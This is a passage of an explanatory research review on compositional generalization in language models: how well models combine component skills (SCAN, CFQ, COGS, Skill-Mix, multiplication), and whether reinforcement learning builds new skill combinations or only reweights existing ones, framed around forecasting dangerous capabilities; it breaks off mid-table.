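People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had seen. Their mistakes followed patterns. About a quarter came from turning each word into a single circle, as if the operations were colours too. People therefore recombine parts very well, but less reliably than the example of John and the girl suggests.

The network was a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small tasks of the same sort. Each task had its own randomly generated rules, so the network had to work out what words like "dax" meant from that task's examples, rather than memorise them, and then combine the meanings. They then tested the network, without adjusting it further, on a set of rules they had kept out of training.

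Over ten training runs, the network averaged 92.9% on the test that people took, and the best run scored 100%. The most capable versions also scored over 99% on 26 operations that had never occurred in training. A network with the same architecture, trained in the ordinary way on just the 14 examples, scored zero in all ten runs, even though the researchers stopped each run at the point most favourable to it. Its accuracy did not improve when they first trained it on the 100,000 tasks without the examples that explained each task's words.

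Lake and Baroni also report that when they sampled the best run's answers at random, instead of taking its top choice, it was right 82.4% of the time, very close to the human figure. This is less impressive because they had chosen the mix of training answers to match people's accuracy, giving the network the correct answer to only about 80% of the questions and a typical human mistake for the rest. The 92.9% is better evidence of what the network learned to do.

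The network's failures matter just as much for predicting capabilities. The researchers trained further versions for two standard benchmarks, SCAN and COGS. These made errors on fewer than 1% of the items that used words in new combinations, but they failed every item that needed a longer answer than those in training or a more complex sentence structure. In the invented language, the network correctly produced 77.8% of the answers that were longer than its examples, but its training tasks had included answers of up to eight circles. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network "must be optimized for the kinds of generalizations it will be asked to make". The failure on longer answers is relevant to a developer who worries about long attacks.

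Fodor and McLaughlin could fairly take all this as support for their view that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity. But two networks with the same design scored zero and 92.9%, and the difference came from how the researchers trained them and what examples the networks could use. We therefore have to ask whether a particular course of training makes a particular network systematic, and for which combinations, rather than whether neural networks in general are systematic.

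This result partly supports the proposal to predict capabilities from component skills, because it suggests that the proposal's second premise, that post-training will combine the skills, can be true. But the network learned to combine words in a tiny artificial language, by practising on combinations with correct answers to learn from. That doesn't show that a large model will learn to combine skills from rewards alone, or from training that never requires it to combine the relevant ones.

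The experiment also suggests that a model's ability to combine skills may depend on how the task is presented. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave the colour task to GPT-4, which had no special training for it. Its best average score was 58%, with all the questions in one prompt and everything sorted from short to long. Shuffling the order lowered the average to 14%. Newer models are far more capable, but testing a combination in only one format can still give a misleading result.

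### How practice joins steps together

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to teach language models to combine skills cite an older theory from psychology about how separate steps might become one skill. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed that people begin with facts about a task and follow them like written instructions. This is slow and fills up working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once. With practice, the mind turns the facts into rules of the form "if the goal is this and the situation is that, do the following".

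In Anderson's theory, practice changes a person's rules through two processes. Composition merges two rules that apply one after the other into a single rule. Proceduralization writes the necessary facts into the rule, so the person no longer has to look them up. Anderson's example is dialling Mary's telephone number. At first, one rule dials the first digit and another finds and dials the next. Composition merges them into a rule that dials two digits. Proceduralization then replaces "the first digit" and "the next digit" with the actual digits, 4 and 3. After enough practice, one rule dials the whole number. In the simplest version of the theory, each round of practice halves the number of steps, so a task of eight steps takes four, then two, then one.

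Anderson saw signs of this in a geometry student. The first time the student needed a certain rule about triangles, he reread it, checked it piece by piece and lost track of his own results. After four more problems, he recognised at once that the rule applied. This evidence comes from one student, although Anderson argues that the same processes explain several laboratory findings about practice.

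The theory limits what practice can combine. A merged rule with too many conditions to fit in working memory never applies, so it can't merge any further. Anderson also proposed that steps merge only if they serve connected goals, and that such steps can merge even when something unrelated happens between them. Otherwise, a child who heard the teacher's footsteps while doing sums could end up with a useless rule about addition and footsteps.

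Anderson's learner is a classical system, built from symbols and explicit rules, but even when it has all the separate rules, it needs practice to merge them into one skill. It must also be able to get through the steps in order, however slowly, before composition can merge them. GRPO is roughly similar in that it can't learn from a problem until the model has produced at least one complete solution. The similarity is limited, since a language model doesn't store its skills as a list of rules that training merges in pairs.

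If something similar happens in language models, a tester should measure how the base model does on each step and also check whether it can complete the whole sequence at all, perhaps with a written plan to follow. The tester should also expect some combined skills to be narrow, like the rule that dials Mary's number quickly but can't dial anyone else's. A model that has practised one chain of skills may do no better on another chain of the same skills, so the test has to include combinations the model did not practise in training.

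## How well do language models combine skills without training on the combination?

A compositional generalization benchmark tests a model on new combinations of parts it saw in training. The designer chooses the parts and the rules for combining them, generates the combinations, and splits them so that every part appears in the training set but some combinations appear only in the test set. Most designers also try a random split, in which the test examples are new but no particular kind of combination is missing from training. A model that does well on the random split but badly on the first split has learned the task without learning to recombine the parts.

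### "Jump" and "jump twice"

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). It uses a made-up language of 13 words for steering an imaginary agent. The command "jump" means JUMP, "jump left" means LTURN JUMP (turn left, then jump), and "jump thrice after walk" means WALK JUMP JUMP JUMP. The grammar allows 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions.

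In one test, Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. The networks saw "jump" only as a command on its own, though they saw it often, in about 10% of their training. They saw the other verbs in all kinds of longer commands too, such as "walk twice". They were then tested on the longer commands that contain "jump". To answer "jump twice" correctly with JUMP JUMP, a network had to combine two things it had met in training: "jump" means JUMP, and "twice" means doing something two times. The best network got 1.2% of these commands right.

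| Commands kept for the test | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks also learned "turn left" only as a separate command, yet they combined it well because commands such as "walk left" also require a left turn. The networks had therefore seen that action within many sequences, whereas they had seen the action JUMP only by itself.

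One network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but failed the easier command "jump right and turn left". A tester who tried only the harder command would have wrongly assumed that the network could do the easier one.

The low score on the length test reflects unfamiliar combinations as well as longer answers. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test's commands contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which never appears in training because it takes 24 actions by itself, more than any training example.

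### What CFQ and COGS added

Lake and Baroni chose by hand which combinations to hold out. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced this choice with a calculation. Their benchmark, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?", which a network must translate into database queries. They call each rule used to generate a question an atom, and each group of rules applied together a compound. They then divide the questions so that atoms are about equally common in training and test while compounds differ as much as possible. The difference between the two sets of compounds is

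D = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

where p is a compound's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all compounds. Suppose there are only two compounds, and the second makes up 90% of the test. If it makes up 10% of the training set, D is about 0.15. If it never appears in training, D is about 0.87. The measure therefore depends mostly on whether a combination appears in training at all, and much less on how often.

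Three network designs scored at least 97% on a random split of CFQ and between 15% and 19% on the most divergent splits. Compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in their accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11–22%. The failures were therefore predictable, which is encouraging for forecasting. But calculating compound divergence requires a complete list of the rules and a record of the training data. Nobody has such a list for breaking into computer networks, and it would be difficult to count every combination of hacking skills in trillions of words of text.

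COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether a network can turn ordinary English sentences into formal statements of their meaning. A phrase like "the cake on the plate" might appear only as the object of a verb in training, but as the subject in the test. Networks scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on new combinations. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point could change its score on new combinations by 6–8 points.

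### Larger models on the same tests

Training on huge amounts of text greatly changed these results. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), a version of GPT-3 scored 99.7% on SCAN's length test without any training on SCAN. The prompt contained eight examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones and 14 of translating short commands into actions. The model solved the pieces in order, with its earlier answers in context. Without the splitting step, the same model scored 16.2%.

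But the prompt helped a lot. Its 14 translation examples covered the meaning of all SCAN commands, and the splitting examples showed the model how to break a command into parts. The model could also shorten long answers by writing "LOOK" * 2, which a script then expanded into actions. The experiment shows that the model could combine the parts when given a plan, but not that it would have found the plan by itself.

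In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), Fu and Liu used supervised fine-tuning to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on the benchmarks' training sets. The models scored 81% and 82% on COGS, and between 74% and 91% on CFQ's most divergent divisions, where the 2019 networks had averaged below 20%. They still scored only 12% and 18% on SCAN's length test. Small transformers without pre-training do even worse, scoring zero on the "jump" test in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026).

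*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (October 2026) compares a general-purpose frontier agent with two models trained specifically to control robots. The task was to place a bookmark and then a pen on an open book. The robot models had practised putting a bookmark on a book and a pen in a holder or on a ruler, but never a pen on a book. They failed all ten attempts, often stopping after the bookmark. The agent succeeded ten times out of ten without a demonstration. This is only one task, and it required a new placement as well as a new sequence, but practice on separate skills was less useful here than a general ability to follow instructions.

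### Answering both halves but not the whole

A language model may know that the ancient monument Taq-i Kisra is in Iraq and that the capital of Iraq is Baghdad, but still fail when asked for the capital of the country where Taq-i Kisra stands. Ofir Press and colleagues called this the "compositionality gap" in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed combined questions whose parts they could answer.

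*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models. The gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets every part right. If a model gets both parts right on 80 questions and the combination right on 48 of those, the gap is 40%. The table gives results for four tasks with 100 questions each.

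| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o, then o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 49% → 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. Llama 3 did not improve between the 70-billion-parameter version and the instruction-trained 405-billion version. The reasoning models, which write out steps before answering, did better, even with a limit of 2,000 tokens for those steps. We can't attribute the whole difference to the written steps, because o4-mini differs from GPT-4o in other ways.

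Khandelwal and Pavlick also report evidence against relying on component tests. Across their 18 tasks, how often a small Llama 3 model got all the parts right did not correlate with how often it also got the combination right. But this model answered immediately, without writing any steps, which makes combining much harder. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, read three birth years and three statements of the form "X was born in the same year as Y." When they had to name a birth year that took two steps to work out, without writing any reasoning, none reliably beat random guessing.

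Research on models' internal activity, described in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), suggests a reason. A model often finds the intermediate answer, Iraq in our example, but its later layers don't use it. If the model writes "Iraq" down, it can read it like any other word in the text. A developer who plans to train a reasoning model should therefore let the base model write out its steps when testing combinations. Otherwise the test may measure a difficulty that the finished model won't have.

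### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that writing out the steps is not always enough. They tested models on tasks made up of many easy steps. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6, then multiply 7 by 4 to get 28 and add the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. Longer numbers need more of the same steps, but GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger multiplications. It also fell to nearly zero on logic puzzles that use clues about who lives in which house, and with which pet, as the number of houses and attributes grew.

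Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications and 41,000 puzzles didn't remove the limit. The model became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

They then checked the models' working. Usually, more wrong intermediate results came from correct operations on numbers that were already wrong than from mistakes in the operations themselves. The models could do the single steps but had trouble combining them in sequence. On one size of multiplication absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised the answers, so a correct result was poor evidence that it could carry out the steps.

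Dziri and colleagues also argued that long chains are bound to fail. Let ε be the chance of a new mistake at each step, and c the chance that a later step puts a wrong chain right again. The probability that a very long chain ends correctly is then at most

c / (c + ε)

If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, the limit is about 9%. The assumption that c is tiny was reasonable for a model that never checks its work, because once it was wrong, it could reach the right result only by luck. But if a model does check its work and c rises to 50%, with ε still at 1%, the limit becomes about 98%.

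Later models do better at multiplication but still have limits. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on numbers of up to eight digits, while the accuracy of smaller models collapsed at four digits. All the models failed at 15 digits. In *Close enough?* (2026), two very small Qwen3.5 models still made mistakes on two-digit multiplication, more often when the problem required more carrying. A model that can run code doesn't need to do the multiplication itself, so arithmetic scores are a poor guide to what an agent with tools can do. The puzzle scores from 2023 are an even poorer guide to current models, because they come from models that had no training in long reasoning.

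### Combining skills in writing

Many real skills lack the exact rules of SCAN and multiplication. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested such skills, using 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. The model is given k skills and one topic, all chosen at random, and must write a text on that topic that uses all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences.

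For one prompt, GPT-4 had to write a text about duelling that used a metaphor, some everyday physics, a statistical syllogism and a self-serving bias. Its duellist called a fight a "dance with steel" and victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". The duellist claimed to be nimble because most famous duellists are, and said that only uneven ground could explain a defeat. The answer used all four skills but was one sentence too long. GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check its answer.

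Another model grades the answers. The strictest version of the test leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill if the answer mentions it by name. The table shows how often the best of three answers got full marks from GPT-4.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 66% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 12% | 0% | not tested |
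| 6 | 8% | not tested | not tested |

When asked to combine five skills, GPT-4 earned 79% of the available skill points on average, although it rarely got everything right. GPT-4 also graded its own answers. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 more reliable than the other grader they tried, but they noticed that models tended to favour answers from their own family. Human graders disagreed too much to provide a clear standard either.

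Yu and colleagues also tried to show that GPT-4 was not just repeating combinations from its training text. They used a public collection of text with at most 50 billion sentences, and estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of them and an average topic in at most 0.22%. The expected number of sentences with a particular set of five skills and a topic is then at most

0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

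So at most about 7% of the possible combinations appear in the collection. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have involved new combinations. With six skills, the figures are 0.1% and 8%, so nearly all of its successes did. This reasoning assumes that skills appear in sentences independently of one another, which the researchers checked only for pairs, and that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, resembled the public collection.

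GPT-4's scores date from 2023, and stronger models have appeared since. Yu and colleagues also saw early signs that fine-tuning on example answers raises the score. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), fine-tunes models on texts with up to three skills and tests them on up to five, including skills absent from the fine-tuning. This makes it more like SCAN, where the designer controls what the model has practised.

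### Using the benchmarks as forecasts

Most of these benchmarks measure a model's current ability, but a developer wants to know what it will be able to do after reinforcement learning. Lake and Baroni's results show that a model's initial score can badly underestimate how well it will do after a little more training. When they added eight longer "jump" commands to the training set, the best network's score on the remaining ones rose from about 1% to 38%. With 16 it reached 78%, and with 32 it reached 88%.

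Those networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, and they practised some of the relevant combinations. Practice on the parts alone may help much less. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on single data-structure operations, and the gains did not reliably carry over to sequences of operations.

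Fu and Liu tested models before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. On SCAN's length test, a fine-tuned model was right on its first attempt 11% of the time (pass@1) and at least once in ten attempts 24% of the time (pass@10). After GRPO, its pass@1 rose to 19% or 24%, depending on the reward, but its pass@10 was still 24%. On one of the CFQ tests, pass@1 rose from 78% to as much as 83%, which was also the pass@10 before GRPO. In both cases, pass@10 on the whole task before GRPO closely predicted the best pass@1 afterwards.

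A component score would have been misleading. Even after GRPO, the best version's answers on the SCAN test contained 98% of the required kinds of action, but only 23% of the answers were completely right. The component score ignores the order of the actions and how often each one occurs, so a stricter score might have been less misleading. The experiment also covers only two tests and a fairly small model. Still, it supports testing the whole task wherever the base model succeeds at least occasionally.

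Predictions from component scores also depend on which skills the tester chose to measure. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a tiny model could multiply single digits, keep track of zeros and add two numbers almost perfectly, but it scored zero on multiplying longer numbers. The required format made it add as many as nine numbers in one step, which it could not do. A tester who had measured only the first three skills would have expected it to succeed.

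A model may not combine the component skills that a test designer expects it to use. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined a small Llama 3 model's internal activity while it answered questions. When it had to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name, even when the answer was right. Testing whether that model can name directors would therefore be a poor way to predict whether it can give their birth years. The form of the answer also matters. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of how the COGS benchmark writes out meanings strongly affect scores.

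It is also hard to be sure that a combination is new to a model trained on much of the internet. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced words in a benchmark with words absent from the pre-training data. Pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, but those of networks without pre-training did not, so some of the pretrained models' apparent skill at combining came from already knowing the words. Dziri and colleagues likewise found that the problems their model got right shared more of their intermediate calculations with its training data than the ones it got wrong. A model that has memorised a dangerous procedure may be able to carry it out whether or not it can combine skills, but its success then gives a developer little reason to expect that it can carry out procedures nobody has written down.

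## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to combine skills it already has?

Reinforcement learning might raise a model's score on a hard task by reweighting, which means making the model more likely to produce a complete solution that it already produced occasionally. Or it might lead the model to combine its skills in a way it almost never did before. If training only reweights, a developer can forecast its effect without component tests, by giving the base model the whole task many times and seeing which solutions turn up. Fu and Liu's results are consistent with reweighting alone, since pass@10 before training closely predicted pass@1 afterwards. Component tests are useful mainly if training can also build combinations that the base model almost never produces.

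### More reliable, but on fewer problems

The best-known evidence for reweighting is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

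Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and training raises its success rate on one to 90% but lowers its rate on the other to zero. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern. After training, the number of problems a model solved almost every time increased, but so did the number it never solved. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

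A model given many attempts can also reach correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school mathematics test. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing almost never works because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

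Their argument from perplexity is weaker. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, which the researchers take as a sign that the base model could have written them. They checked this on only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so a rare but decisive step can have little effect on it. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token with a one-in-a-million probability raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

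Newer models show the same crossover. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. Given up to 64 attempts, the untrained model also solved all of them. The same paper found that longer training added some reasoning ability, though this contributed much less to the model's gains than better formatting did.

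Some apparent exceptions come from unfair comparisons. A prompt template that stops the base model from thinking at length artificially lowers its score. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that comparing the trained model with that score makes the number of newly solvable problems look much larger.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model that had learned from the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and it outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. The limit they found therefore applies to reinforcement learning, not to all post-training. They also present it as a limit of current methods. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 slightly improved the trained model's pass@k, and they left open whether a model trained at a much larger scale would overtake the base model.

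The result is less surprising given that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. But the model might still learn to combine skills from easier problems and then use what it learned on harder ones.

### Learning to nest string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They suspected that earlier studies had used tasks on which base models already did well given enough attempts, so training did little to encourage new skills. So they invented a task that the model could not have seen in pre-training.

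The task uses 25 small functions that change a string of characters. For example, func_16 removes immediate repeats, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts marks around every character, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". The names are meaningless so that a model can't guess what a function does from its name. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, and so on. The order matters. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 gives "«a»«b»", while the opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»", because the marks separate the two a's before func_16 can remove one.

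The researchers first taught the individual functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that had already been post-trained. They showed it the functions' definitions, collected its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed. All later prompts gave only the functions' names. They divided the functions into two groups, continued training on problems that used one group, and tested the model on problems that used the other.

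| Further training | Score at Level 2 | Score at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27–30% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised the Level 3 score, which started at about 5%, and raised the Level 4 score from about 1% to 15%. The model had not practised either level or any combination of the functions in the test.

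The results for the model trained only on single functions show that component tests can greatly overestimate how well a model combines skills. The model solved about 90% of Level 1 problems, so if errors were independent, it would have solved about 81% of Level 2 problems and 73% of Level 3 problems. It solved fewer than a quarter at Level 2 and almost none at Level 3. Even the model that had learned to combine functions fell far short of the predicted rates.

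The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the model's answers to Level 3 problems by what went wrong. Before reinforcement learning on combinations, most failures came from ignoring the nesting altogether, for example by working out only one function. After this training, the model never did this, and it got 28% of the problems right. Component skills now mattered more, since in 55% of its answers the model understood the nesting but made a mistake in one of the functions.

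Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems hardly helped. One difference is that GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, while rejection fine-tuning discards them. The experiment doesn't show whether this difference explains the result, and another supervised method might have done better.

### Carrying the skill over to another task

The same paper tested whether the ability to combine skills would carry over to Countdown, a number puzzle. The player gets a few numbers and has to reach a target using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With 4, 3, 2, 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

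A model that had learned the basic skills for both Countdown and the string task solved about 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%. Reinforcement learning that included two-function string problems raised it to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model trained this way also solved about 6% of puzzles with four numbers, while the other models were near zero. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not Countdown's basic skills failed completely.

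This is the paper's most worrying result for anyone testing dangerous capabilities. It suggests that training a model to combine skills on harmless tasks could also improve its performance on a dangerous task, if it already has the component skills for that task. A list of the training tasks would then not be enough to rule out a gain on the dangerous one. But the evidence is one transfer between two artificial tasks in one fairly small model.

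### Does a widening gap mean a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues used pass@k to answer Yue's team directly. At Levels 1 and 2, the untrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew, just as in the earlier study. On harder problems, the trained model's lead grew instead. At Level 5, it rose from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues attribute the earlier result to testing and training on problems that base models could already solve.

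This reply shows that the base model does not always catch up, but it doesn't prove that the trained model's solutions were absent before training. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 100. With a single attempt, the gap is about 1 point. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model almost always succeeds at least once and the base model does so about 10% of the time, so the gap is about 90 points. With 100,000 attempts, both almost always succeed and the gap disappears. A gap that widens up to 1,000 attempts may therefore come from a new solution or from a very rare one that training made more common.

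No experiment can completely separate new capabilities from existing but very unlikely ones, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Both teams accept this. Yuan and colleagues stopped at about 1,000 attempts because any reasonable model would eventually succeed if it could try forever. A developer doesn't have to settle what counts as "new". If a capability goes from one success in a million attempts to one in three, no practical test of the whole task would have revealed it beforehand.

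The two findings are compatible because they concern different starting points. Qu builds on this by measuring both component coverage and full-solution support before training.

### Equal starting scores, different gains

If component skills predict gains, two models with the same score on the whole task but different component skills should improve by different amounts. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*.

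Their task requires a model to combine facts it remembers with facts in its prompt. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember who the editor's business partner is. The researchers invented the people and their biographies, so the model couldn't have learned these facts in pre-training. The questions took two to five steps. Some tests used familiar sequences of relations (such as "business partner, then occupation") with different people, others put familiar relations in new sequences, and the hardest included relations that no training question had used.

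The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model. The researchers fine-tuned one version separately on the two component skills, which were answering questions from memory and answering them from the prompt. They fine-tuned another version on the composite task.

| Supervised fine-tuning on | Familiar sequences | New sequences | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two component skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
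| The composite task | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Practising the two skills separately did not teach the model to combine them well. On familiar questions, models that practised only one skill scored 94% when answering from memory and 99% when answering from the prompt, but the model that practised both scored 35% on questions that needed both skills together. Practising these combined questions directly worked much better, except on relations the model had not practised.

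The researchers then gave several models the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 composite questions. One model had both component skills, and two others had only one each. Two more had already trained on a small part of the composite data, enough to start with about the same score as the model with both skills.

The model with both skills nearly doubled its score on all three kinds of test. The two models trained on the composite had started with the same score as that model, but they barely improved. The models with only one skill improved more than the composite-trained models but remained far behind. The starting scores therefore predicted the gains poorly.

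This is the strongest evidence so far that component skills can predict gains better than a starting score. Most studies compare models that differ in both, so it isn't clear which explains the improvement. Here the models had about the same starting scores and went through the same reinforcement learning, which leaves the earlier fine-tuning as the explanation.

But the earlier fine-tuning changed more than the component skills. A model trained on written examples of a composite task may memorise particular sequences and then explore too little for reinforcement learning to help. The component-trained model had also seen more examples, about 90,000 compared with roughly 18,000 and 36,000. A separate experiment makes this difference in examples less of a concern. When the researchers matched the number of examples and the number of steps per question, component training still led to better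 results after reinforcement learning at every amount of data tested.

The starting scores were also equal only in average accuracy, so the models could still have differed in how many questions they would get right with many attempts. Some of the pass@k evidence suggests otherwise, though. The model with both skills kept a clear lead over its untrained version even at 512 attempts, so extra attempts did not make up for the missing training. The untrained version of the composite-trained model caught up with it by 32 attempts.

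On questions that the model with both skills still got wrong after reinforcement learning, the first error also moved from about 18% of the way through the solution to about 72%. It had usually been in reading a fact from the prompt, but after training it was usually in remembering a fact. As in the string experiment, training fixed how the model combined the skills but left errors in the component skills.

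Just 50 composite questions were enough to improve the model's score significantly, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers therefore can't assume that a small amount of composite data in a later training stage is harmless.

### Practising steps and practising sequences

He and colleagues compared practice on single steps with practice on sequences of steps, using five kinds of data structure (ways for a program to store information). In a single-step problem, the model might insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence, it would then delete the number at position 0, insert 5 at position 1, and report only the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].

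They distinguish three levels of composition:

- **One skill, repeated.** The model performs insertion after insertion. The difficulty is to stay correct over many steps.
- **Several skills in a row.** Insertions and deletions alternate, so the model also has to switch between skills.
- **Branches that merge.** The model has to work out separate results and then combine them, as when someone adds up each half of a list and then adds the two totals. It must find and use results from much earlier in its work.

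For each level, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single steps and another on sequences, with the same number of updates. All the training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

Single-step training improved the single steps but helped only a little with repeated insertions. When the sequences mixed insertions and deletions, it helped little or not at all, and two models from other families showed the same result. The largest difference came with merging branches. Every version of the model could do the single steps almost perfectly, but the one trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task as the problems grew. Training on sequences worked much better in all three cases, and it usually improved the single steps about as much as training on them directly did. However, scores on merging branches still dropped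 sharply on longer problems.

Part of the explanation is that errors compound. He's team also point out that a model meets different situations inside a sequence from those it practised alone. They prove that

P(the sequence fails) ≤ C × ε

where ε is the model's average error rate on the single steps it practised, and C measures how well that practice covers the situations in a sequence. In the best case, C equals the number of steps. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, at most 20% of sequences fail. But if one kind of situation is ten times as common in the sequences as in the single-step practice, C is at least 200. The limit is then above 100%, so a 1% error rate guarantees nothing. The model may still do well, because the formula gives only a worst case.

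When branches merge, the model can choose among several next steps at some points, a situation that never occurs in single-step practice. Even a perfect score on the single steps therefore doesn't limit how often the model fails.

A tester can infer much more about component skills from success on the whole task than about the whole task from success on the components. For example, if a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that fails 10% of sequences can get the first step wrong at most 10% of the time.

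The researchers found the same difference in a small test with software tools. Practice on requests that needed several tool calls carried over to requests that needed one, but practice on single-call requests did not carry over well to those that needed several. The calls were parallel, so the test is weaker evidence about long chains in which each action depends on the last. Training on sequences helped only modestly when a new task needed a skill the model had not practised.

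### Chaining ordinary mathematics problems

Invented functions and small data structures are very different from the tasks that developers train models on. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead used ordinary mathematics problems, joined in pairs so that a model needs the answer to the first to solve the second.

For example, in one problem the model has to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. In another, it has to simplify an expression that contains the number 1. To combine the two problems, the researchers called the first answer X, replaced the 1 with Y, and added that Y is 6 less than X. The reward depends only on the final answer, but the model has to find X first. Only 0.43% of the solutions the researchers analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong value for X.

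They trained four Qwen3 base models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on either 12,000 ordinary problems or 12,000 pairs. Training on pairs raised the average score on six standard benchmarks more than training on ordinary problems did, by 2.2 to 3.4 points for three of the models and 11.5 points for the largest. However, the largest model's score after ordinary training was unusually low, below that of the 14-billion-parameter model.

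The difference was much larger on chains of three problems, which were longer than anything in either training set. This test compared the models trained on ordinary problems and on pairs, averaging eight attempts per chain.

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on pairs |
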